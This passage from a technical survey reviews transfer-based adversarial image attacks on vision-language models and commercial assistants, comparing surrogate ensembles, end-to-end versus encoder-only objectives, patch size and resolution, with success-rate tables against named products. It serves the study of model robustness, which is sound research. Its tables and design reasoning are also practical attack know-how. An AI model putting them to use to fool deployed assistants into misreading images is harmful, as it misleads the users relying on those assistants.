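| Image captioning | 8/255 | 84.8% | 47.1% |
| Text recognition | 16/255 | 31% | 24% |

Attacks on text recognition succeeded less often than attacks on captioning on both models, despite twice the budget. The gap was larger on GPT-4o, where captioning was easy to attack, than on Claude 3.5. One likely reason for the gap is that a caption only has to be right in general terms, while a word has to be right letter by letter. A CLIP embedding that summarises a whole picture probably preserves the subject better than the exact spelling of a sign.

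Hu and colleagues reached a much higher captioning success rate on Claude 3.5 than M-Attack's 29%, at half the budget. The two papers may have counted successes differently, so this doesn't show that the attack by Hu and colleagues was stronger. Both text-recognition figures are for models from 2024, and the 2026 studies above tested captioning and question answering but not text recognition, so the high captioning rates may not apply to attacks that try to make a current model misread a price or a name in a document.

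## Is a whole open vision-language model a better surrogate than an encoder alone?

Most of the attacks above optimise only an encoder's output. This can make a victim model describe a market, but it gives the attacker little control over the exact words. An end-to-end attack on an open VLM optimises the image to produce chosen text, so it does give that control, at least on the surrogate. In published comparisons, this has not made the images transfer better. Open VLMs have been more useful as a source of extra image features, which attackers combine with those of CLIP encoders.

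### What the language model adds and costs

An end-to-end attacker chooses a prompt q and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, then looks for the perturbation that makes this answer most probable:

maximise Σₜ log p( yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c(f(x_s + δ)), q ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the vision encoder, c is the connector and p is the language model's probability for the next token. Each token has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can target a particular price or name. An untargeted version lowers the probability of the answer the model would otherwise give.

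By the chain rule, the pixel gradient in an end-to-end attack is Jᵀd, where the matrix J records how strongly each encoder output responds to each pixel value and d is the direction in which those outputs should move. An encoder-only attack on the same encoder has the same J but takes d from the target's embedding, while the end-to-end attack gets d from the connector and language model. The end-to-end d therefore excludes changes that this connector discards.

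That efficiency can hurt transfer. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, and the surrogate's connector passes on only the first while the victim's passes on only the second. The attacker can move the encoder's output by a distance of 1. An end-to-end attack puts all of that movement into the first number, so the surrogate's language model receives a change of 1 and the victim's receives none. An encoder-only attack that moves both numbers equally gives each language model a change of about 0.71. Real connectors overlap far more than this, but the example shows how an image can overfit to one connector. It can also overfit to one prompt, because d depends on q.

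The attacker also has to keep the language model in memory and run every step of the attack through it. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-VL-235B takes up about 470 GB, while its vision encoder takes up less than 1 GB. Attackers therefore tend to use small VLMs, but even these are slower to attack than an encoder alone. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.4 seconds per image for an end-to-end attack on BLIP-2, whose language model has 2.7 billion parameters, and 5.6 and 5.9 seconds for two simple encoder-only attacks on CLIP ViT-L/14.

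### A direct comparison

The same team compared the transfer of these attacks. The end-to-end method, which Schlarmann and Hein published in 2023, pushes BLIP-2's output away from its original answer. The encoder-only attacks all used CLIP ViT-L/14:

- The attack by Cui and colleagues moves the image's embedding away from that of its caption.
- Attack-Bard, from Dong and colleagues, moves the image's features away from those of the clean image.
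- VT-Attack disturbs individual patch vectors, the relations between them and the overall meaning.

All four attacks are untargeted and ran for 100 steps at a budget of 8/255. A VLM judge received the clean image and the victim's caption of the altered one. An attack succeeded if the judge decided that the caption couldn't reasonably describe the clean image.

| Victim | Victim's encoder | End-to-end on BLIP-2 | Cui and colleagues | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack |
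|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4% | 41.8% | 38.4% | 46.0% |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.4% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 84.4% | 26.8% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 31.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.2% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 23.2% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 28.2% |

The results in the first three rows mostly reflect a network shared by surrogate and victim. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same encoder as the encoder-only attacks, and BLIP-2 is the end-to-end attack's own surrogate, so that attack's 84.4% on it is a white-box result. On the last three victims, which don't share an encoder with either surrogate, the end-to-end attack did about as well as the two simpler encoder-only attacks and 5 to 9 points worse than VT-Attack.

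Even the small successes in those rows may be partly due to judge errors. One weak method, which skips random patches in the backward pass, left the CLIP similarity between LLaVA's captions and the clean images unchanged at 0.315, yet the judge counted 17.6% of its images as successes. The judge probably rejects a similar share of ordinary captions. If so, success rates in the low twenties are barely above the baseline.

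In one classification test, the victim model sorts small pictures into ten categories. The five victims not known to share an encoder with either surrogate (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Kimi-VL, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) had an average error rate of 10% on clean images. The end-to-end attack raised it to 26%, Attack-Bard and the attack by Cui and colleagues to 37%, and VT-Attack to 43%. On GPT-4o, the error rate was 12.4% under the end-to-end attack and 21% to 27% under the encoder-only attacks. On BLIP-2, VT-Attack matched the white-box attack's error rate of 82.8%, although it ran on a different encoder.

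In a third test, with questions about text in pictures, the methods performed similarly. On the same five victims, the end-to-end attack was always within 5 points of the encoder-only attacks. The end-to-end attack's reported average over all eight victims, 62.6%, is too high, since the individual figures average 59.2%.

Comparing BLIP-2 with CLIP ViT-L/14 doesn't isolate the effect of adding a language model, because the two also have different encoders. Zhang, Bai and colleagues could have separated the two effects by running an encoder-only attack on BLIP-2's own encoder, but they didn't. They also used only one open VLM, which is old and small. Their encoder-only attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 53% to 64% of images with three CLIP surrogates, but they reported no end-to-end result for that model.

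### Where encoder-only attacks lose their effect

An adversarial image made on an encoder alone may barely change the output of the victim's encoder, or may change it only in patches that the language model hardly uses, so that the answer stays the same.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared attention maps to see how well models agree on which patches matter. For each pair of maps, they took the 20% most important patches in each and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. Two random selections would score about 0.11. LLaVA's map scored 0.112 against that of CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.109 against that of CLIP ViT-B/16, so they agreed no better than chance. This is surprising for ViT-L/14, because LLaVA's own encoder is a model of that type. An encoder's attention map seems to be a poor predictor of which patches the language model will use to write its answer.

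A map that takes the caption into account did better. Grad-ECLIP, an existing method for explaining CLIP, computes the similarity between an image and its caption and scores each patch by its contribution to that similarity. Its map scored 0.223 against LLaVA's, meaning the two shared about 36% of their top patches, compared with 20% by chance. Hiding the patches that Grad-ECLIP ranked highest removed more of the original keywords from the victim's caption than hiding the same number at random.

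VT-Attack largely missed these patches. The places where it most changed CLIP's features had an overlap of 0.13 with Grad-ECLIP's top patches, again close to chance, and it reached only 41% of those patches. Some of its changes fell on backgrounds, and others covered only part of a dog or a face.

The team's own attack, Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), gives these patches more of the budget. GPT-4o first writes a short caption of the source image, and Grad-ECLIP turns the caption into a score m for each pixel. The limit for pixel i is then

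εᵢ = ε × [ r + (1 − r) × mᵢ / m̄ ]

where m̄ is the average score and r the share of the budget that GDA spreads evenly. The attack also moves the image away from its caption and from the clean image in CLIP, and does the same for the patches that belong to each noun in the caption. The quality of the caption matters little. With BLIP-2 writing it, the success rate on LLaVA was 55.3% instead of 55.4%.

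GDA beat VT-Attack on captioning with most victim models, but it has a looser limit on pixel changes. The average pixel may change by 8/255, but at r = 0.4, the setting whose results match the main table, a pixel with three times the average score may change by 17.6/255. The comparison is fair at r = 1, where every pixel has the usual limit.

| Victim | VT-Attack | GDA, equal limits | GDA, adjusted limits |
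|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

Most of the lead disappears under equal perturbation limits. The better objective contributes a few points at most, and the rest comes from allowing larger changes in important parts of the image. This is consistent with VISTA's results on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it also mattered where the perturbation was placed, but it doesn't show that placement would have helped without larger changes.

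The explanation also suggests why a whole VLM wasn't a better surrogate. An end-to-end gradient accounts for which patches the surrogate's language model uses. This helps the attack on that model, but the advantage doesn't transfer if other models rely on different patches.

When the attacker lacked the victim's weights, using several encoders made far more difference in these tests than choosing between end-to-end and encoder-only attacks. With a single CLIP encoder, GDA succeeded on 16.6% of images against GPT-4o and 12.4% against Gemini 2.0. With three CLIP encoders and random changes to the input at each step, it succeeded on 80.0% and 66.8%. An ensemble of three encoders also takes much less compute than one of three VLMs.

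### MPCAttack

Attackers can use an open VLM without optimising the text it generates. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPCAttack, which combines encoders that learned in different ways. It uses three CLIP models, the small open VLM InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder from Meta that learned from images without captions. InternVL3's vision encoder supplies image features, and its language model writes captions of the source and target images. The attack then mixes the captions' CLIP text embeddings with the CLIP image embeddings. It never optimises what InternVL3 would write about the altered image, so it isn't end-to-end.

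For each image, the attack scales the features from CLIP, InternVL3 and DINOv2 to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. It then pulls the altered image's vector towards the target's and pushes it away from the source's, using a loss like the matching test that trains CLIP. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that joining the features lets the attack balance the encoders adaptively. The formula doesn't support this. A vector joined from three unit vectors has length √3, so the cosine similarity of two such vectors is

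cos(z_adv, z_t) = (cos₁ + cos₂ + cos₃) / 3

This is a plain average of the three similarities, which is also how M-Attack combines its surrogates. The new elements are the push away from the source, the captions and the choice of encoders.

The push has to be moderate, because an image can move far from its source without getting close to the target. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave it too much weight, untargeted success on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 83.6% to 90.3%, but targeted success fell from 31.7% to 11.9%.

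The paper's supplement isolates the effect of encoder choice by adding InternVL3 and DINOv2 to two earlier attacks. The table gives targeted success rates on 1,000 image pairs.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack, more encoders | FOA-Attack | FOA-Attack, more encoders | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1% | 79.7% | 72.3% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
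| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9% | 69.6% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 73.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 31.0% | 33.0% | 38.3% | 42.4% | 58.2% |

The extra encoders improved both attacks on every victim model by 2 to 13 points. InternVL3-8B belongs to the same family as one of the surrogates, so some gain on it is unsurprising, but the gains on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA were about as large. With the extra encoders, FOA-Attack matched MPCAttack on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA and fell short only on GLM-4.1V, by 16 points.

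MPCAttack also raised success rates on older commercial models. It reached 88.0% on GPT-5 and 78.9% on Gemini 2.0, compared with 69.3% and 50.4% for FOA-Attack. It barely helped on Claude 3.5, where it reached 8.2% and FOA-Attack reached 7.3%.

### Mixed ensembles on the 2026 models

Zhao and colleagues tested MPCAttack on newer models, and also ran M-Attack-V2 with the same kinds of surrogate. "Mixed" in the table means that the ensemble includes InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 as well as CLIP. Each rate comes from 100 image pairs with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

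| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | mixed, with 3 CLIP | 48% | 38% | 49% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 | mixed, with 3 CLIP | 74% | 62% | 81% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 CLIP only | 60% | 61% | 76% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 | mixed, with 4 CLIP | 73% | 75% | 83% | 99% |

Adding InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to the four CLIP encoders raised M-Attack-V2's success rate by 13 points on Astra, 14 on Sol and 7 on Luna. The true gain on Astra may be only 4 or 5 points, because the version with four CLIP encoders scored 68% and 69% there in the other runs described earlier. The mixed ensemble beat every run of the four-encoder version on all three GPT-6 models, so it's fairly clear that the additions help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

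The result on Sol is another reason for caution. When Zhao and colleagues left out one of the four CLIP encoders, the mixed ensemble's rate on Sol fell from 75% to 62%, about the same as with CLIP alone. Leaving it out made almost no difference on Astra and Luna.

The optimisation method mattered more than the surrogates. With identical encoders, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models. Even with CLIP encoders alone, it beat MPCAttack on all three. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, every version scored at least 95%, which leaves no room to measure a gain.

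### Language supervision or a different kind of encoder?

Mixed ensembles may do better for several reasons. InternVL3's encoder was trained together with a language model, so its features may resemble those inside commercial assistants. DINOv2 was trained on images alone and may capture visual detail that CLIP ignores. Adding any two networks may also help, however they were trained. Zhao and colleagues always added InternVL3 and DINOv2 together, and nobody has added two more CLIP encoders as a control.

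Earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that a surrogate doesn't need language supervision. They ran M-Attack-V2 on pairs of encoders, including two DINOv2 models with 14-pixel patches. The closest comparison is a pair of CLIP models with the same patch size.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
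| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Adversarial images made on encoders trained without captions led GPT-4o to describe the target scene almost as often as images made on CLIP encoders did. On Claude 3.7, both encoder pairs with 14-pixel patches failed, while a CLIP pair with larger patches succeeded. Patch size, which the next section covers, therefore made a bigger difference on that model than language supervision.

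DINOv2 can also replace a CLIP encoder in a larger ensemble. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the largest of their four CLIP encoders with DINOv2-B, success rates on the same three victims fell by only 1 to 4 points. On GPT-4o, however, the share of images that conveyed every target keyword dropped from 40% to 19%. The large CLIP encoder seems to have helped with detail, which could be due to its size or its training on captions.

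Zhang, Bai and colleagues' results on LLaVA are less favourable to DINOv2. Attack-Bard is the fairest comparison because it uses only image features, while some of the other attacks need a caption embedding that DINOv2 can't provide. Its success rate was 16.4% with DINOv2-B as the surrogate, about the rate at which the judge rejects ordinary captions. The rate was 21.0% with CLIP ViT-B/16, 24.6% with SigLIP and 38.4% with CLIP ViT-L/14. LLaVA's encoder is itself a CLIP model, which gives surrogates with similar training an advantage they may not have on GPT-4o. The attack was also weaker, with half the budget and no averaging over crops.

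These experiments fit best with the view that variety among the encoders produces the gain. Language supervision helps when the victim's encoder had it too, but surrogates without it can still succeed, and no result so far requires gradients from a language model. An easy test would be to add InternVL3 and DINOv2 to the CLIP ensemble one at a time, compare each with a control that adds extra CLIP encoders instead, and repeat each run often enough to measure differences of a few points.

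## Do the size, resolution and patch size of the surrogate encoder matter?

Patch size has the clearest effect of the three properties. Some victim models respond mainly to images made on large-patch encoders, while others respond better to images made on small-patch encoders. Larger encoders have not proved to be better surrogates, and studies have not isolated the effect of input resolution.

### The usual surrogates

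An encoder that cuts an image R pixels wide into patches P pixels wide produces (R/P)² patches. The table gives the figures for the CLIP encoders that attackers use most and for the higher-resolution version of L/14.

| CLIP encoder | Weights in the image encoder | Input width | Patches | Cost of one pass (B/32 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 88 million | 224 pixels | 49 | 1 |
| B/16 | 86 million | 224 pixels | 196 | 4 |
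| L/14 | about 300 million | 224 pixels | 256 | 19 |
| L/14, larger input | about 300 million | 336 pixels | 576 | 48 |
| g/14 | 1.01 billion | 224 pixels | 256 | 60 |

The number of weights depends almost entirely on the number of layers and the length d of the vectors inside them, since each layer has about 12d² weights. B/16 and B/32 both have 12 layers and vectors of length 768, so these layers have about 85 million weights in each model. Patch size mainly affects the input layer, which turns the pixels of a patch into a vector. That layer has 2.4 million weights in B/32 and 0.6 million in B/16, so the model with larger patches is slightly bigger.

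Patch size has a much larger effect on computation. Zhao and colleagues approximate the computation in one layer as 12Nd² + 4N²d, where N is the number of vectors it processes. The last column of the table applies this formula to every layer, counting one class token in addition to the patches. B/16 needs four times as much computation as B/32, though they have nearly the same number of weights.

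"G/14" refers to different encoders in different papers. Nie and colleagues use it for g/14, the model in the table, while M-Attack-V2 uses it for ViT-bigG/14, which is nearly twice as large.

### Size

The simplest test is to run one attack on single encoders of different sizes, as Zhao and colleagues did with AttackVLM on B/16, B/32 and a CLIP model trained on image-text pairs from LAION. The attack succeeded on 0% to 5% of 100 image pairs against six commercial models of 2026, and on 1% to 4% of 1,000 pairs against five of them. It also failed in the earlier comparison by Li and colleagues, where the LAION-trained encoder was g/14, which has about 12 times as many weights as B/16.

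These results say little about size, because an attack that almost always fails can't show which surrogate is better.

A single encoder can be enough for O-Attack. Nie and colleagues tested the attack on six commercial models with different sets of CLIP surrogates, and these are the average success rates.

| Surrogates | O-Attack |
|---|---|
| One encoder | 60.0% |
| Two encoders, weaker pair | 70.3% |
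| Two encoders, stronger pair | 74.9% |
| Three encoders (g/14, B/16, B/32) | 81.4% |
| Four encoders (with a LAION-trained B/32) | 82.2% |

With one encoder, the rates on the six victim models ranged from 48.6% to 71.3%. On the same models, M-Attack averaged 39.7% and FOA-Attack 46.2%, although both used three encoders. The optimisation method therefore matters more than the number of surrogates. The experiment tested only one encoder on its own, so it can't show whether a large encoder would beat a small one.

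The number of surrogates matters separately from their size. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the success rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. O-Attack's results roughly fit this. Going from one encoder to two added 12.6 points on average. At that rate, three encoders should reach about 80% and four about 85%, close to the measured 81.4% and 82.2%. The fourth encoder added less than predicted, perhaps because the set already included a B/32.

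Because of this effect, an improvement from adding a large encoder to an ensemble doesn't show that size helps. Adding another small encoder might have helped just as much.

### Separating size from training data

Zhao and colleagues also measured transfer between individual encoders. They made 1,000 adversarial images on each of ten encoders, without crop averaging or auxiliary targets, and scored how well the images transferred to the other nine. The score, which involves no language model, appears to be the cosine similarity between the other encoder's embeddings of the altered image and its target.

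The cleanest comparison of size uses three DINOv2 encoders with the same patch size and training images. The small, base and large versions have about 21, 86 and 300 million weights. Their average transfer scores on the seven encoders outside the DINOv2 family were 0.36, 0.35 and 0.31, so the largest transferred worst.

OpenAI's CLIP models show the same pattern. B/16 transferred better than L/14 to each of the eight other encoders (0.33 against 0.28 on average), although L/14 has more than three times as many weights. Both learned from OpenAI's image-text pairs, but their patches differ slightly in size, so this comparison isolates the effect of model size less well.

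Training data had an effect of similar size. B/16 and B/32 each come in two versions, one trained by OpenAI on 400 million pairs and one trained on about two billion pairs from LAION. The LAION version scored about 0.03 higher on average for both architectures. It did better on seven of the eight other encoders with B/16 and on six with B/32.

The effects of training data and size are therefore hard to separate in the attacks on commercial models. The usual three surrogates are B/16 and B/32, which come from OpenAI, and g/14, which was trained on LAION. Since g/14 differs from the other two in size, training data and patch size, any of these could be the reason if removing it weakens an attack.

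One result in the same test seems to favour larger encoders but is hard to interpret. A LAION-trained encoder with 14-pixel patches had the second-highest average of the ten, at 0.39. The results label it L/14, but the paper's list of surrogates contains no LAION-trained L/14, only the larger H/14 and bigG/14. The LAION-trained B/32 had the highest average, 0.40, with only 88 million weights, and it is the kind of encoder that takes the least compute to run.

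### Fine detail and overall shape

Li and colleagues magnified the perturbations made on each of their three CLIP encoders. The encoders with 14-pixel and 16-pixel patches produced finer detail, while the one with 32-pixel patches better preserved the target's overall structure. They therefore combined the three patch sizes. Their evidence is a few printed pictures, but later measurements support part of the finding.

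One explanation is that B/32's first layer discards much of each patch. A 32-pixel patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which B/32 reduces to a vector of 768. At least three quarters of the independent directions in which a patch can change therefore have no effect on the encoder's output. If a perturbation were spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, at most a quarter of its squared size could affect the output. A 16-pixel patch holds 768 numbers and also becomes a vector of 768, so in principle every change can affect B/16's output.

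This should make transfer between the two patch sizes uneven. An image made on B/16 may depend on fine changes that B/32 discards, while an image made on B/32 can't, because those changes don't affect B/32's gradient. The next table shows the scores from Zhao and colleagues for the four B-size encoders, which have nearly the same number of weights, so size doesn't explain the differences in score.

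| Image made on | Score in B/16, OpenAI | Score in B/16, LAION | Score in B/32, OpenAI | Score in B/32, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, OpenAI | – | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| B/16, LAION | 0.57 | – | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| B/32, OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 0.49 |
| B/32, LAION | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | – |

Images transferred well from encoders with large patches to encoders with small ones, but not in the other direction. In the two B/16 columns, images made on B/32 did about as well as images made on the other B/16. In the two B/32 columns, images made on B/16 did much worse than images made on the other B/32. Similarities should be compared only within a column, because different encoders can give unrelated images different similarities.

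### Which patch size works on which victim

The best patch size also depends on the commercial model being attacked. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with pairs of CLIP encoders that share a patch size. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate, followed by the share of images that conveyed every target keyword. The last row gives results for the full ensemble of B/16, two B/32 models and bigG/14.

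| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 32-pixel patches | 79% / 13% | 70% / 6% | 59% / 7% |
| Two with 16-pixel patches | 96% / 21% | 16% / 1% | 91% / 15% |
| Two with 14-pixel patches | 94% / 24% | 6% / 0% | 92% / 23% |
| Four with mixed patches | 99% / 40% | 67% / 11% | 97% / 22% |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison. Each uses one OpenAI and one LAION model of the B size, so they differ in patch size but not in model size or training data. Reducing the patch size from 32 to 16 pixels raised the success rate by 17 points on GPT-4o and 32 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 54 points on Claude 3.7. With 100 images per cell, chance can't explain any of these differences.

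Smaller patches also conveyed more of the target on GPT-4o and Gemini. As the patches shrank from 32 to 14 pixels, the share of images with every keyword rose from 13% to 24% on GPT-4o and from 7% to 23% on Gemini. This fits the claim that small patches add detail, although the 14-pixel pair also includes the largest encoder.

Claude 3.7 seems insensitive to whatever the small-patch encoders add. Its encoder might use large patches, or Anthropic might process uploaded pictures in a way that removes fine changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is vulnerable even to M-Attack, so the advantage of large-patch encoders may not apply to newer Claude models.

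The mixed ensemble did about as well on each victim as the best pair for that victim. Its success rate was higher than the average of the pairs' rates, which was about 31% on Claude 3.7. Apparently one perturbation can hold both coarse and fine changes. Combining several patch sizes is therefore a good choice when an attacker doesn't know which one works best on a victim.

### Choosing an ensemble

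To build their ensemble, Zhao and colleagues first excluded the large DINOv2 and BLIP-2 because images made on them transferred poorly. They then compared pairs of encoders with the same patch size. They kept the pair with 32-pixel patches, which worked best on Claude 3.7, and tried six combinations of it with two other encoders.

The choice of those two encoders made little difference to the success rate. The six combinations scored 97% to 99% on GPT-4o, 59% to 73% on Claude 3.7 and 90% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final choice was not the best on Claude, where replacing OpenAI's B/16 with the LAION version raised the rate from 67% to 73%. Most of these gaps are within sampling error.

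The 14-pixel encoder seems to matter more for detail than for the success rate. A combination of two B/32 and two B/16 models, with no 14-pixel encoder, had success rates of 99% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude, almost the same as the chosen ensemble's. But only 26% of its images conveyed every keyword on GPT-4o, compared with 40% for the chosen ensemble.

Zhao and colleagues chose the ensemble by its results on the same three victims they used to compare the combinations, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. Every combination also included both B/32 models, so the test doesn't show whether one would have been enough. The newer GPT-6 results only partly answer this. Removing the LAION-trained B/32 weakened the mixed ensemble on GPT-6.1 Sol but not on Astra or Luna.

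X-Transfer, published in 2025, automatically selects its surrogates from a large pool of CLIP encoders, while UnivIntruder uses a single public CLIP model. Both attacks make a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that can be added to many different pictures. This is harder than optimising a new perturbation for each picture, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those above.

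### Resolution

The usual CLIP surrogates take images 224 pixels wide, and Li and colleagues resize their source images to that width before the attack. A victim model may process the finished picture at another size. What happens to the perturbation depends on how the victim prepares its images:

- An encoder with a fixed, larger input enlarges the picture, for example to 336 or 448 pixels.
- An encoder that works at native resolution keeps the picture near its original size, so its patches cover about as many pixels as their nominal width.
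- A model that uses tiling cuts a large picture into pieces and encodes each one separately, often along with a small version of the whole.

If the victim enlarges a 224-pixel image to width R, a patch of width p spans only p × 224/R pixels of the original, so a 14-pixel patch spans 9.3 original pixels at an input width of 336 and 7 at 448. The victim therefore divides the perturbation into a finer grid than any of the surrogates do when they process the whole image.

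Random cropping exposes the image to part of this change during the attack. M-Attack enlarges its smallest crops by a factor of 1.41, so a 14-pixel patch covers only 9.9 original pixels, close to the 9.3 it covers in a 336-pixel encoder. An encoder with a 448-pixel input magnifies the picture by a factor of 2, which is outside the range of scales used in the attack. Exposure to different scales may be another reason why cropping helps, but no experiment has separated this effect from the others.

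Resizing also smooths the perturbation. Doubling the width by bilinear interpolation, a common method, gives each new pixel a weighted average of four old ones, with weights of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. If the changes to neighbouring pixels were independent and equally large, their typical size would fall to

√(81 + 9 + 9 + 1) / 16 = 0.625

of the original, so a change of 16/255 would shrink to about 10/255. A change that is the same across a whole region would keep its full size. Shrinking a picture to half its width by averaging blocks of four pixels would cut independent changes to 50% and again leave uniform ones intact.

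Coarse perturbations should therefore survive resizing better than fine ones. Resizing would mainly weaken attacks that rely on small-patch encoders, which may explain the results on Claude 3.7. Losing part of the perturbation could matter a great deal on victim models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, where M-Attack's success depends strongly on the size of the perturbation.

Tiling complicates the attack further when the adversarial picture is part of a larger image, because a tile boundary can cut through the picture and the downscaled copy of the whole image shrinks it. A picture uploaded on its own at 224 pixels normally fits in one tile, and the victim model only enlarges it.

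The available evidence on resolution is indirect. Qwen3-VL reads pictures at close to their native resolution, and InternVL 3.5 uses 448-pixel tiles. Using surrogates with 224-pixel inputs, Nie and colleagues fooled Qwen3-VL on 88.3% of images and InternVL 3.5 on 90.4%. A mismatch in resolution therefore doesn't prevent transfer, but these rates don't show how much higher they would be without the mismatch. The two victims also differ in their encoders and training.

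The comparison by Zhao and colleagues can't show whether resolution matters, because all its CLIP encoders take 224-pixel inputs. A direct test would be straightforward, since OpenAI released L/14 in both a 224-pixel and a 336-pixel version, with the same patch size, nearly the same number of weights and the same source of training data. Running the same attack on each version, and showing the resulting images to victim models with known input sizes, would separate the effect of resolution from that of the other properties.

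## Do vision encoders learn the same features, and does that explain the transfer?

The small CLIP encoders that attackers use differ in size, patch size and training from the encoders inside large assistants, yet adversarial images made on the small encoders often fool the large ones. The usual explanation is that all these networks learn to arrange pictures in much the same way. If photographs of markets sit close together in both a small encoder and a large one, a pixel change that moves another picture towards them in the small encoder may do the same in the large one. There is good evidence that capable networks group ordinary images in similar ways, but much less evidence that this similarity makes adversarial images transfer.

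### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training goals, data and type of input. It gives two main reasons. Fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for a few, and a larger network is more likely to find the best of them.

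"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by checking which images each model places near each other. For every image, it lists the k nearest images in each of two models and calculates the share that appears in both lists. With k = 10 and six images in common, the score is 0.6. Models that did well on a broad set of vision tasks agreed with one another more than weak models did. Better language models also grouped captions more like vision models grouped the matching pictures. The language models agreed most with CLIP models, which learn from captions.

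Some attack results don't fit the convergence hypothesis well. If strong models converge, a larger and more capable surrogate should resemble the victim more, and its images should transfer better. But in the encoder-to-encoder tests by Zhao and colleagues, the largest DINOv2 model transferred worse than the smaller DINOv2 models, and a small B/32 model transferred best of all. Newer victims should also have become easier to fool with CLIP-based images. Anthropic's models did become easier to fool, but OpenAI's became harder. Neither result refutes the hypothesis, since a surrogate's images can transfer poorly for other reasons and a vendor can train a model to resist such images.

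### Measuring similarity with CKA

Nie and colleagues, who developed O-Attack, compared encoders with centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, show the same n images to two encoders and collect the outputs in two tables, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per output number. Then subtract each column's average. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the outputs have no linear relation.

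Suppose two encoders each process four photographs: a dog outdoors, a dog indoors, a cat outdoors and a cat indoors. Encoder A outputs two numbers for each photograph, 2 for a dog or −2 for a cat, then 1 for outdoors or −1 for indoors. Encoder B outputs 1 or −1 for the animal and 2 or −2 for the setting. If the rows of X and Y are the outputs of A and B, then YᵀX has 8 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator of the CKA is 64 + 64 = 128. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 4 and 16, so each has a Frobenius norm of √272, and the CKA is 128/272, or 0.47. Both encoders record the same two facts, but A places photographs of the same animal closest together, while B places photographs with the same setting closest together.

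Suppose instead that encoder B outputs the setting first, as 1 or −1, then the animal, as 2 or −2. Its CKA with encoder A is now 1, because all the distances between the pictures match. CKA ignores the order of the outputs, which makes sense here because a victim's connector is trained on its own encoder's outputs, whatever their order.

### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a raw CKA score can be high even for unrelated networks. One cause is width, the number of outputs. If two encoders output independent random noise of width d for n images, their expected CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.43 for 1,000 images and CLIP B/16's width of 768. Real encoders' outputs vary mostly along far fewer than d directions, so their chance score is lower, but it still rises with width. Nearest-neighbour scores hardly have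 this problem. With k = 10 and 1,024 images, unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbours.

The other cause is selection. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. This raises the score even if no layers are related, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the images of one model, so that the rows no longer correspond, and recomputing the score many times. They count only the similarity that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models on 204 model pairs. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their neighbouring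 items increasingly matched those of the vision models, but the distances between items didn't match.

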